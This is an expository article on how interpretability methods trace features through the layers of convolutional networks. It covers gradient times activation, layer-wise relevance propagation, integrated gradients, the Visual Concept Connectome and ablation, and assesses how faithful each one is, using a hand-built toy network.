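# How faithfully explanations trace features through the layers of convolutional networks

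## What it means to trace a feature back through a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, that passes a picture through a stack of layers to produce an answer, often the name of the object in the picture. Each layer applies small filters to the output of the layer before it, and training sets the numbers in those filters. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts how the design became standard in computer vision after a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reached an error rate of 15.3% in an image-recognition contest, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. In such networks, the early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and the deeper layers to parts and whole objects.

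A layer's features are the patterns it represents. Tracing a feature means working out which features in earlier layers (those closer to the image) contributed to it, and by how much.

Much of the current work goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) on the image classifier InceptionV1. In a middle layer called mixed4c, they found a car detector and argued that the network assembles it from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The layout of the weights fits this reading, since windows raise the car detector's activation when they appear at the top of the filter, and wheels do so at the bottom. Olah and colleagues call their general claims about features and circuits speculative. Their claim about the car detector is more specific and can be tested, because anyone who understands the connections should be able to predict the effect of editing the weights.

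They did this work largely by hand. Later methods automate it and score each connection by using gradients, switching features off, or fitting a statistical model to the network's activity.

### Channels, activation maps and receptive fields

A convolutional layer outputs K channels, each an H by W grid of numbers called an activation map. A high value in the map means that the channel's pattern is present at that place in the image. Layer conv4_3 of VGG-16, a much-studied classifier, has 512 channels with 28 by 28 maps for an image of the usual size. That is about 400,000 numbers per image in one layer, far more than a person can inspect, so every tracing method keeps a few features and drops the rest.

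Each channel has its own filter. To get the channel's value at one position, the network multiplies the earlier activations under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a function called ReLU:

later activation = ReLU(bias + sum of weight × earlier activation)

The sum runs over all the earlier channels and all the positions under the filter. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network slides the same filter across the whole grid, so a wheel detector works wherever the wheel is.

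In favourable cases, researchers can read the weights directly. In InceptionV1, for example, channels that detect curves in a particular orientation draw on detectors for smaller curves in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues plotted the 5-by-5 grid of weights between two such channels and saw a band of positive weights in the shape of the larger curve. Small curves facing the opposite way had negative weights, so they inhibit the detector. The plot is a simplification, because its weights are the product of two successive filters, and multiplying them ignores the ReLU in between.

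Contributions from earlier features are added together before the ReLU, so it is clear how much each one contributed to the sum. The ReLU then turns any negative sum into zero, so an earlier feature that lowers the sum from −1 to −5 doesn't change the output.

The receptive field of a value in an activation map is the part of the image that can affect that value. With 3-by-3 filters it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, and it grows faster when the network shrinks its maps between layers. A value deep in the network therefore depends on earlier features at many positions. Tracing methods usually simplify this. Some add up a channel's contributions over the whole map. *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) averages them to rank the channels, then follows each chosen channel back from its most important position.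 Both approaches lose some of the spatial layout (wheels below, windows above) that made the car detector convincing.

### Three things called a feature

The simplest choice is to treat each channel as a feature. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) does this and, like many other papers, calls the whole channel a "neuron". A channel is a real component of the network, so it's easy to find again, switch off or edit.

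A feature can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of channels, such as 0.8 times one channel plus 0.6 times another. *Zoom In* uses this general definition, under which a single channel is the special case where all the other weights are zero. A direction can capture a pattern that no single channel represents, but researchers first have to find the direction.

A feature can also be defined by a cluster of activations. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) cut images of one class into segments according to the network's activations. They run each segment through the network, average its activations over space, and group the resulting vectors. The centre of each group is a feature, so no one has to name the patterns in advance.

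Kowal and colleagues object that methods based on single channels overlook that one channel can carry more than one pattern. Kwon and colleagues reply that clusters don't line up with the network's components, so it is hard to say where in the network a pattern arises. Both objections seem right, and a graph has the same weakness as the channels or clusters used as its nodes.

The objection to channels is that some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several distinct things. In one well-documented case, a channel of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and visualisations show separate patterns rather than something subtle that cats and cars share. Polysemantic channels make tracing much harder. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, 25 connections run through the same weights and can't be considered one at a time.

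In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied one such channel, channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, another standard classifier. It responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they computed the average contribution of every channel in the preceding layer. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.47, where 1 would mean the same mixture of earlier channels and 0 an unrelated one. They then divided the incoming connections between two new channels. On clock images, one behaved much like the original while the other stayed mostly inactive, and on cauliflower images the roles were reversed. The two patterns therefore drive the original channel partly through different connections, which a connection score averaged over all images would blend together.

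It is less clear why networks form polysemantic channels. Olah and colleagues suspected that doing so saves space. In the layer after the car detector, they found the car feature spread over several channels that mostly detect dogs, rather than in a clean car detector. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still tell them apart. They called this superposition, and the term now covers any case in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that polysemantic units don't prove superposition. Such units also appear when a network has enough dimensions but its feature directions don't line up with the channels, and even in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network.

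### What a traced graph contains

A traced graph has features from several layers as its nodes. Each edge runs from an earlier feature to a later one and has a connection score. Because all edges run forward, the graph has no loops. It may describe a single image, a class of images or a whole dataset. These graphs can differ, because an edge that matters for one image can have a score close to zero when averaged over many.

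The graph that Kowal and colleagues built for the class "tow truck" covers every convolutional layer of VGG-16. In the ninth layer, a feature they describe as "wheel on the road" has edges from two features in the eighth, one for wheels and one for patches of asphalt. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, drew a graph for one photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. It starts from a channel they call "animal on branch" and leads back to channels for horizontal wood and for colourful feathers, with a percentage on each edge. The researchers chose all these names by looking at example images.

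Not all circuit methods trace how one feature contributes to another. Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, note that many approaches to vision models select the important components without modelling the connections between them. The resulting list of components doesn't show whether a wheel detector contributed to the car detector or only mattered elsewhere in the network.

A more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, which shows where in the picture the evidence was by colouring each pixel according to its importance for the final answer. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the head, around the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape made the difference. When they broke the same prediction down by channel, the feature with the largest share was a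 dotted texture, mostly on the bird's body. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, points out more generally that heatmaps leave out how a model represents the pixels and uses them from layer to layer. The mathematics behind heatmaps can also be applied to the inner layers, and several of the connection scores in use are computed that way.

### Faithful or merely plausible

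The "wheel on the road" graph is appealing because it resembles an explanation a person would give, which is a reason for caution. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction does not depend on language.

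Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the sensible-looking explanations go with the correct answers, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because people would have to know how the model reasons to judge an explanation's faithfulness, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

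Their argument applies to judging an explanation by how it looks. It doesn't rule out checking an explanation against the weights, which for a small enough circuit is ordinary mathematics. Olah and colleagues tested their account of curve detectors by setting all the weights of one by hand, and the result largely reproduced the original detector.

Plausibility can affect a graph at several points, including its labels and its edges. People usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and co-workers in which random directions in a model produced coherent-looking sets of top examples about as often as real neurons did. For edges, Kwon and colleagues keep a connection only if the two channels also share enough of their most strongly activating images, because they regard links between unrelated patterns as spurious.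 This filter makes graphs tidier, but it would also remove connections between patterns that look unrelated to us, even though the network may well use them.

Faithfulness is more than one property. Researchers can test it only indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. For traced graphs, it helps to separate three questions.

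A connection score between neighbouring layers can be checked against a clear standard. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) spells out that, before the ReLU, the exact contribution of an earlier channel is its weight times its activation. Once a ReLU or several layers lie in between, there is no single agreed way to divide up the result. Matching a layer's outputs doesn't show that an explanation matches its computation either. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a simplified replacement for a layer that computes absolute values as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When he repeated one data point often enough in the training data, the replacement acquired a feature that fired specifically on that point, although the original layer treats it like any other.

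A feature's score can be arithmetically exact and still fail to predict what an intervention on that feature does. An intervention, written do(x), externally sets the feature to a value, which is different from observing that the feature has that value. The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces the feature's activation with zero, an average or a value from another image and then runs the rest of the network. Suppose a feature contributes −2 to a sum that is already −3 without it. A score of −2 is correct, but removing the feature doesn't change the ReLU's output, which is zero for both −5 and −3.

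The whole graph accounts for the output if its features reproduce the behaviour alone (sufficiency) and the behaviour fails without them (necessity). A graph can omit much of what matters even if every edge has a sound score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that standard tests sometimes give a higher score to the one that reproduces the intact model less well, apparently because the parts that remain receive inputs they would never get in normal operation. A graph can also reproduce the output by the wrong route. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows replacements that match the behaviour while turning a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. This loses the intermediate steps needed to explain how wheel features become car features.

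### A small example network

We can rarely say what the correct connection scores would be in a real classifier. Comparing scores with the correct ones is easier in a network with hand-set weights. The example network has three earlier features, a1, a2 and a3, and two later ones, b and c. Each feature is a single number, as if its activation map had only one position.

The features a1 and a2 are each 1 on half of the images, independently of one another, and otherwise 0. The feature a3 has the same value as a1 on 90% of images and the opposite value on the rest, and it feeds nothing. The later features are

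b = ReLU(2a1 + 2a2 − 3)

c = ReLU(a1 + a2) − ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1)

| a1 | a2 | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So b is active only when both inputs are, while c is active when either is. The second ReLU in c caps the sum, so that two active inputs count no more than one. Such logic is plausible, since Olah and colleagues report circuits in InceptionV1 that compute AND, OR and XOR over high-level visual features.

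For example, a1 could detect wheels, a2 windows, a3 road surface and b cars, while c responds to any part of a vehicle. An edge from road to car would be wrong, because a3 appears in neither formula. It would still look sensible in a graph, since roads usually appear where wheels do.

The hardest image for a scoring method is the one on which all three earlier features are 1. Then b and c are also 1, so someone who records only the five activations cannot tell the AND from the OR, or the wheel from the road. Even if the formulas are known, the method has to divide b's activation between two inputs that were both needed, and c's activation between two inputs when either would have been enough.

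## Scoring connections with gradients and propagated relevance

Gradients require the least computation of any way to score a connection. A gradient is the rate at which the later feature changes when the earlier one changes slightly. Training a network already requires gradients, so every deep-learning library can compute them. One backward pass gives the gradients of a later feature with respect to every feature in an earlier layer.

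A gradient alone isn't enough, because an earlier feature can have a large gradient on an image where it is absent. Activation alone isn't enough either. In a photo of a horse with a rider, the most active channels may respond to the rider and have nothing to do with detecting the horse, as Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, point out. Many methods therefore multiply the two:

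connection score = earlier activation × gradient of the later activation

### Gradient times activation

On the hardest image for the small example network, all three earlier features are 1. The sum inside b is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the ReLU is active and b rises by 2 for each unit of a1 or a2. Both activations are 1, so each scores 2. The feature c is the difference between two ReLUs, and a small rise in a1 raises both by the same amount, so c doesn't change. Here a1 and a2 each score 0. The road feature a3 correctly scores 0 for both b and c.

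These scores don't add up to the later activation. b is 1, but its scores add up to 4, because the bias of −3 isn't assigned to either input. c is also 1, but its scores add up to 0. The zeros are accurate for small changes, since a slightly weaker wheel would leave c unchanged. But c is active only because of a1 and a2, and neither gets any credit, a problem researchers call saturation.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, search for circuits using this kind of score, which they call Cross-Layer Attribution. The user supplies a few images of a pattern. For each image and each pair of channels in successive layers, the method multiplies the size of the earlier activation by the gradient of the norm of the later channel's map. The norm (the square root of the sum of squares) reduces the map to one number, to which strongly active positions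 contribute most. The method then averages the results over the images.

Averaging scores over images helps with saturation. Over all the images of the example network, the average score from a1 to c is 0.25, because a1 scores 1 on the quarter of images where it is active and a2 is not. (This assumes the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero is 0, as software usually does.) The average score from a1 to b is 0.5.

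To turn the scores into a circuit, Rajaram and colleagues fix a number k of channels per layer. They start with the k channels in the first layer that have the highest total scores. In each later layer, they pick the k channels that receive the most from those chosen in the layer before. They then sweep back and forth through the layers, choosing the channels again on each sweep, until the selection stops changing.

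With k = 5 and 100 photos of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the search recovered every channel in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1, along with other channels that respond to cars. This is encouraging, but the two methods aren't independent, because the gradient between neighbouring layers is computed from the same weights that Olah and colleagues examined.

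A second test used pictures that each combine two objects, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas. Rajaram and colleagues trained InceptionV1 to name the pairs, a task the network could solve by first detecting each object. They looked for the circuit of a single object and blocked the information flowing through its first two layers. Accuracy on pairs containing that object fell much further than when they blocked the most active channels, and blocking channels chosen at random or by the size of their weights had almost no effect. After they blocked the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it was about equally likely to name any pair that included a loafer.

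The test supports the choice of channels more than the scores on the edges. Blocking the circuit removes all of its paths at once, so shuffling the scores among the chosen channels would not change the result. Kwon and colleagues also object that the search returns a single circuit for the whole set of examples. Given pictures of several kinds of car, it returns a circuit for what they have in common.

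### Following one position at a time

Gradient-based activation propagation, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the same product but starts from a single position in the later channel's map. They compute the gradient of the activation at that position with respect to each earlier channel and multiply it, point by point, by the earlier channel's activations. This gives one map per earlier channel. The map's average is the connection score, and its highest point is the starting position for the next step. They keep only the few highest-scoring channels (three in their main example). In VGG-16 they take one layer from each of the five stages, so most steps skip some layers. One of their graphs links "person" to channels for a face and a hand, and links the face channel to channels for an eye, a nose and a lower jaw.

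Cheng and colleagues justify the product by arguing that the ReLU of a strongly active feature passes its input unchanged, so the feature's activation equals the weighted sum of its inputs. Their formula leaves out the bias. For b, the weighted sum is 4 but the activation is 1. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of the earlier channels, but it matters to anyone who reads the scores as percentages of the later activation.

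The scores were checked against the drop in the later feature when one earlier channel was replaced with its average activation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the correlation was 0.985 between the class score and the last convolutional stage, and it declined to 0.895 between the two lowest stages. With gradients alone, the correlation was only 0.42 to 0.62. Multiplying gradients by activations is also faster, taking 50 milliseconds per image instead of 10 seconds.

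Some of this agreement follows from the calculation itself, since removing one input from an open ReLU lowers the sum by an amount that depends on the same weight. But agreement across several layers wasn't guaranteed. It makes gradient times activation a good substitute for removing channels one at a time, which takes more compute. The result is little evidence about cases such as c, where either input can replace the other.

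The most convincing use of the method is to explain an error. VGG-16 classified a photo of a dog as a cat with 99% probability. Cheng and colleagues traced the decision to channel 328 in the last convolutional layer, which contributed 32.3%, and from there to channel 330 in an earlier stage. That channel was active at the dog's ear, and the image patches that activate it most are cats' ears. When they covered the ear, the network chose "dog" with 65% probability, as the graph had led them to predict. Because they changed the image and not the channels, the test confirms that the ear mattered but doesn't confirm the particular edge between the two channels.

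### Integrated gradients

Gradient times activation uses the slope at one point, which is why it fails on c. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, averages the slope along a path from a baseline, often all zeros, to the actual input:

score = (activation − baseline) × average gradient along the straight path between them

The scores add up to the change in the later feature between the baseline and the input, so they divide up its activation. The method was designed to explain an output in terms of pixels, but the formula works between any two layers.

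In the example network, a1 and a2 rise together along the path from zero, and both equal t at a fraction t of the way. The sum inside b is then 4t − 3, which is negative until t reaches 0.75. The gradient is therefore 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 2 for the last quarter, which averages 0.5. For c, the first ReLU is active from the start, and the second becomes active at t = 0.5 and cancels the first one's gradient. The gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which also averages 0.5.

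So both inputs of both features score 0.5. This fixes the saturation problem, but an AND and an OR now get the same scores. Each later feature goes from 0 to 1 along the path, and a1 and a2 play identical roles in each formula, so any method that divides that change equally between interchangeable inputs gives each of them 0.5.

The scores depend on the baseline. If a1 is already 1 in the baseline, a2 scores 1 for b and 0 for c, which separates the two features, but a1 always scores 0 because it doesn't change along the path. In a real network with hundreds of channels, nobody knows in advance which baseline would separate the cases that matter.

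### Propagated relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score for a class and divides it among the features of the layer below. It then divides each of those shares in turn, down to the pixels. In the basic rule, a later feature passes on its relevance in proportion to the contributions to its sum:

relevance passed to the earlier feature = (weight × earlier activation) ÷ (sum of all such products) × relevance of the later feature

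An earlier feature's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above. If the sum in the denominator covers only the inputs, total relevance is the same in every layer.

On the example network, the result depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. If b starts with a relevance of 1 and the denominator includes the bias of −3, each input receives 2 ÷ 1 × 1 = 2, and the bias receives −3. If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the formula that Achtibat and colleagues print, each input receives 2 ÷ 4 × 1 = 0.5. For c, each input receives 0 with the bias included and 0.5 without it.

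The first set of numbers is the same as for gradient times activation because the basic rule always gives the gradient times the input in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (a step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood). This happens because the denominator equals the activation at an open ReLU, so the two cancel at every layer. Earlier researchers had shown this equivalence, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) note in *When Explanations Lie*.

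Ordinary LRP merges the relevance from all the features of a layer into one heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues separate the features by conditioning. In a single backward pass, they set the relevance of every channel in a chosen layer to zero, except the one they want to study, and propagate what remains to the input. The heatmap then shows which pixels mattered through that channel. To score a connection between two channels in adjacent layers, they stop one layer below the chosen one and add up the relevance that passes between the two channels over all positions.

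*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the same procedure outside image recognition, to a convolutional network that takes genetic sequences as input. The analysis masks all but one channel of a layer to find which bases affect the prediction for a cell type through that channel.

A score of this kind depends on where the relevance starts, so it isn't quite the contribution of one feature to another. In the graph of the bee-eater, relevance starts from the class, so positions where "animal on branch" helped the classification count for more than positions where the channel was equally active but irrelevant to it. To explain how the network builds the channel, it is better to start the relevance from the channel itself.

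Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people judge if a black border around an image had affected a model's prediction. With the channel-by-channel explanations, participants were right in 89.1% of cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of cases where it didn't. With integrated gradients, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to guessing, although this group was the most confident. The researchers knew the right answers because they controlled the models' training, which makes this a better test than asking people which explanation they prefer. However, they tested heatmaps and example images, not the edges of a graph.

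### Why many rules lose track of the later layers

The basic rule tends to produce noisy heatmaps and becomes unstable when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so researchers have designed other rules. A common one, the z+ rule, keeps only the positive contributions. It gives 0.5 to each input of b and each input of c. For c, it ignores the second ReLU because its contribution is negative, even though c is an OR only because of that ReLU.

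A more serious problem with the z+ rule is that, over many layers, relevance can end up distributed in almost the same way wherever it started. Suppose every layer has two features, and the first passes 60% of its relevance to the first feature below and 40% to the second, while the second does the reverse. Relevance that starts at the first feature splits 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Relevance that starts at the second splits 49.6 to 50.4 after three layers.

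Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. The z+ rule amounts to multiplying together one matrix per layer, each with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which maps every starting vector to a multiple of the same vector. These multiples differ only in size, and rescaling the heatmap removes that difference. The later layers, which determine the class, therefore have almost no effect on the explanation.

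To measure this in real networks, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and propagated both towards the image. At each layer they computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence and ran it on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For nearly all the modified rules they tested, the similarity reached at least 0.99. For the z+ rule it exceeded 0.999999, even in the six-layer network.

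Other tests supported the same conclusion. When Sixt and colleagues asked for explanations of a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the converging methods produced almost identical heatmaps. For VGG-16, the z+ explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. Replacing the parameters of the later layers with random numbers also made little difference to the heatmaps.

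DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that didn't converge. It compares the activations with those for a reference input, such as a blurred version of the image, and propagates the differences. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix, because negative relevance that passes through a negative weight is added to the positive relevance. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence. The basic LRP rule didn't converge, as expected, since it is equivalent to gradient times input. Integrated gradients isn't affected either, because it uses ordinary gradients.

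The z+ rule distorts a traced graph more when relevance passes through more layers. Between neighbouring layers, the scores still differ from one later feature to another because each has its own weights. But if a researcher uses the rule to trace a wheel detector and a dog's-head detector near the top of a network back ten layers, the two lists of important features may be almost the same at any given position in the image, however the network computes the two detectors. In that case, finding the same edge detectors at the end of both chains would not be evidence that the network reuses them.

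Conditioning on a channel doesn't solve this, because convergence starts again below the chosen channel. Some mixtures use the basic rule for the final, fully connected layers and a rule weighted towards positive contributions for the convolutional layers, but these don't solve it either. Sixt and colleagues found that with such a mixture the later layers could strengthen or weaken parts of the heatmap, but not change the detail within them. It is safer to compute every edge separately over a short distance, or to use gradients. Cheng and colleagues ran a randomisation test on their own method, and its heatmaps changed when they scrambled the network's parameters. However, they draw the picture for each node with guided backpropagation, which failed Sixt and colleagues' tests. Their scores may therefore be more trustworthy than the pictures people use to name the features.

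### The Visual Concept Connectome

All of these methods can score connections between channels. Kowal and colleagues wanted to score connections between clusters of activity, which may involve many channels. Their Visual Concept Connectome needs about 50 images of a class and builds the graph in three steps.

Kowal and colleagues start at the highest of the selected layers, where they group the positions in each image's activation maps into segments with similar activations. They then enlarge each segment to the resolution of the next selected layer down, divide it again using that layer's activations, and continue to the lowest layer. The aim is for each segment to reflect what its layer represents. In ResNet-50, the average segment covers 4.2% of the image at the first of four layers and 47.9% at the last. With an older method that segments by colour, the average is about 2% at every layer.

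The nodes are the centres of clusters of segments. Kowal and colleagues start with 25 clusters per layer and discard the small ones. Before running a segment through the network, they blank out everything around it and enlarge it to the size of a full image, so that the surroundings can't influence its activations. But the network never saw such images in training, so it may process a wheel on a blank background differently from a wheel on a truck.

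The last step is to score the edges, which requires a direction for each earlier feature. Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell the feature's segments from random images, using the activations of the earlier layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards the feature. This is a concept activation vector, an idea from an earlier method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how a class score changes when activations move along such a vector. Kowal and colleagues replace the class score with the distance between a segment's activations in the later layer and the centre of the later feature:

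sensitivity = gradient of the distance to the later feature's centre · concept activation vector

The connection score is the share of the later feature's segments with a positive sensitivity.

Counting only signs loses most of the information about strength. A connection scores 1 if the earlier feature has a tiny but consistent effect on all 50 segments, but only 0.6 if it has a huge effect on 30 of them and a slightly negative one on the rest. The darkest lines in the graph therefore show the most consistent connections, which are not necessarily the strongest.

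The formula also has a sign problem. Kowal and colleagues say a positive sensitivity means the earlier feature pushes the activations closer to the later one. But moving closer reduces the distance, so the gradient of the distance along that direction is negative. As written, the formula counts the segments for which the earlier feature pushes the activations away from the later one. The pseudocode in the supplement has no minus sign either, and it counts sensitivities above 1 where the main text has 0. Only the code could show which version produced the published graphs. If it had no minus sign, the dark and light lines between layers should be swapped.

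Even with the sign corrected, distance to a centre is an odd choice. A centre is an average, so the segments lie on all sides of it. Suppose the later feature is a single number with an average of 1. Raising it moves a segment at 0.8 towards the centre and a segment at 1.2 away from it. If the connection is linear and the segments are spread evenly, half of the sensitivities are positive however strong the connection is. Real features have many dimensions and are separated by ReLUs, so their scores can differ from 0.5. Kowal and colleagues also keep only the edges whose scores differ significantly from 0.5, in a test with 20 sets of random images. But the average scores they report for ResNet-50 are close to 0.5 at every step except the last, to the class, where they use the original TCAV formula without any distance.

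### What the validation tested

Kowal and colleagues tested the features and the edges separately. To test the features, they subtracted increasing amounts of a randomly chosen feature from the activations at each of four layers, using 50 random ImageNet classes. In every model, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is lower when the damage is greater. For MobileNetv3, a small convolutional network, it was 0.24 with the features and 0.32 with random directions.

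This is a fairly easy test to pass. The centre of a cluster is an average of real activations, so subtracting it removes much of the layer's usual activity. A random direction among hundreds of channels overlaps little with that activity. Features from a different class would have been a more demanding comparison.

For the edges, they computed each feature's average path strength by averaging the edge scores along each path from the feature to the class, then averaging over all the paths. They then ran the feature's segments through the network and added up the scores for the class. The two quantities were positively correlated in six models, including VGG-16 and ViT-b, a transformer (a network design that doesn't rely on convolution).

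The correlation shows that features with high path strength tend to be typical of the class, but it doesn't test any single connection, such as the one from wheels to "wheel on the road". Averaging the edge scores can also give a high strength to a path with a broken connection. A path with edge scores of 1, 1, 0 and 1 has a strength of 0.75, even though nothing passes through the third edge. Multiplying the scores would give 0.

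Depth may explain part of the correlation. The table lists Kowal and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50. The last column gives the path strength that a typical feature in each layer would have if all its edges had the average score.

| Layer | Average segment (% of image) | Features per class | Average edge score | Typical path strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
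| 3 | 23.9 | 5.1 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Path strength rises with depth, mainly because the high scores of the last step make up a larger part of shorter paths. Segments also grow with depth, and half a tow truck should produce a higher score for "tow truck" than a small patch of brown. If the plots combine features from different layers, path strength and class scores could therefore correlate positively even if the edges between layers were meaningless. Correlating them within each layer would remove this effect. Another weakness is that the sum of class scores depends on how many segments a feature has.

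For the same reason, the positive correlation can't settle the question about the sign. The last edge of every path uses a formula whose sign is not in doubt, and that edge alone could produce the correlation.

The findings about network structure vary in quality. Averaged over 50 classes, the four-layer graphs have many weakly connected features in early layers and a few strongly connected ones in later layers. Near the output, all the models have about two features per class, usually the object and its background. The number of connections per feature falls with depth in convolutional networks but stays about the same in transformers until the last layer. In the graphs that cover every layer, which Kowal and colleagues made for 10 classes, the number of features peaks at around 20, between 30% and 40% of the way through the network.

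The separation into object and background is believable, partly because it is visible in the example images. It also fits the tow truck graph, where both the truck and the surrounding road and trees have strong edges to the class. The feature counts are less certain because the method always starts with 25 clusters and then discards small ones using a threshold that varies by layer. That threshold could cause some of the decline in the number of features.

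The claim that connections get stronger towards the output is the weakest. In the table, the only large increase comes at the step where the formula changes. In the graphs that cover every layer, VGG-16's average scores fall in the later layers, and MobileNetv3's drop sharply just before the end.

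## Scoring connections by switching features off

A gradient describes what happens when an earlier feature changes slightly. Ablation shows what happens when the feature is gone. Researchers replace the earlier feature's activation with another value and recompute the later layer:

connection score = later activation − later activation after the replacement

The score is positive if the earlier feature was raising the later one on that image, and negative if it was lowering it. Each run switches off one earlier feature and shows the effect on every feature in the later layer, so an earlier layer of 512 channels takes 512 runs per image. A backward pass instead covers every earlier feature but only one later feature.

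On the hardest image for the small example network, where every feature is 1, setting a1 to zero lowers the sum inside b from 1 to −1. The ReLU then outputs 0, so b falls from 1 to 0 and a1 scores 1 for b. Gradient times activation gave 2 because the slope doesn't reflect that the ReLU stops at zero. a1 scores 0 for c, which stays at 1 because a2 is enough to keep it active. a2 gets the same scores as a1, and the road feature a3 correctly scores 0 for both b and c.

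### What to put in the feature's place

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary. If a component's output normally varies between 4 and 6, 0 isn't neutral. This matters less for a channel that follows a ReLU, where zero means that the network didn't detect the pattern. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes a similar exception for units whose default value is zero. Even so, setting an edge detector's whole map to zero corresponds to a photograph with no edges in that direction, and few photographs are like that.

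The main alternatives are to replace the feature's activation with its average or with its value on another image. Both remove only what varies between images, so the result depends on which images are used. If they all show tow trucks, for example, the average activation of a wheel detector still indicates a wheel, and the ablation removes little more than the differences between one truck's wheels and another's.

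An average can also be a value that no image produces. In the example network, a1 and a2 are always 0 or 1, but their averages are 0.5. On an image with neither wheels nor windows, c is 0. Replacing both inputs with their averages gives c = ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1, which turns the vehicle-part detector fully on, even though the replacement was meant to remove the evidence for vehicle parts.

Studies of convolutional networks differ on whether to switch a unit off by fixing its output at zero or at its average. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses the average because it preserves the mean signal that later layers receive. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses zero because fixing a unit at its average was found to do more damage.

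*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes using a value from another input as probably the most principled option, since every such value occurs naturally. But natural values can still form an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two features whose joint values fill a disc of radius r. If one image lies at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r), combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes, where all combinations of the features' values can occur.

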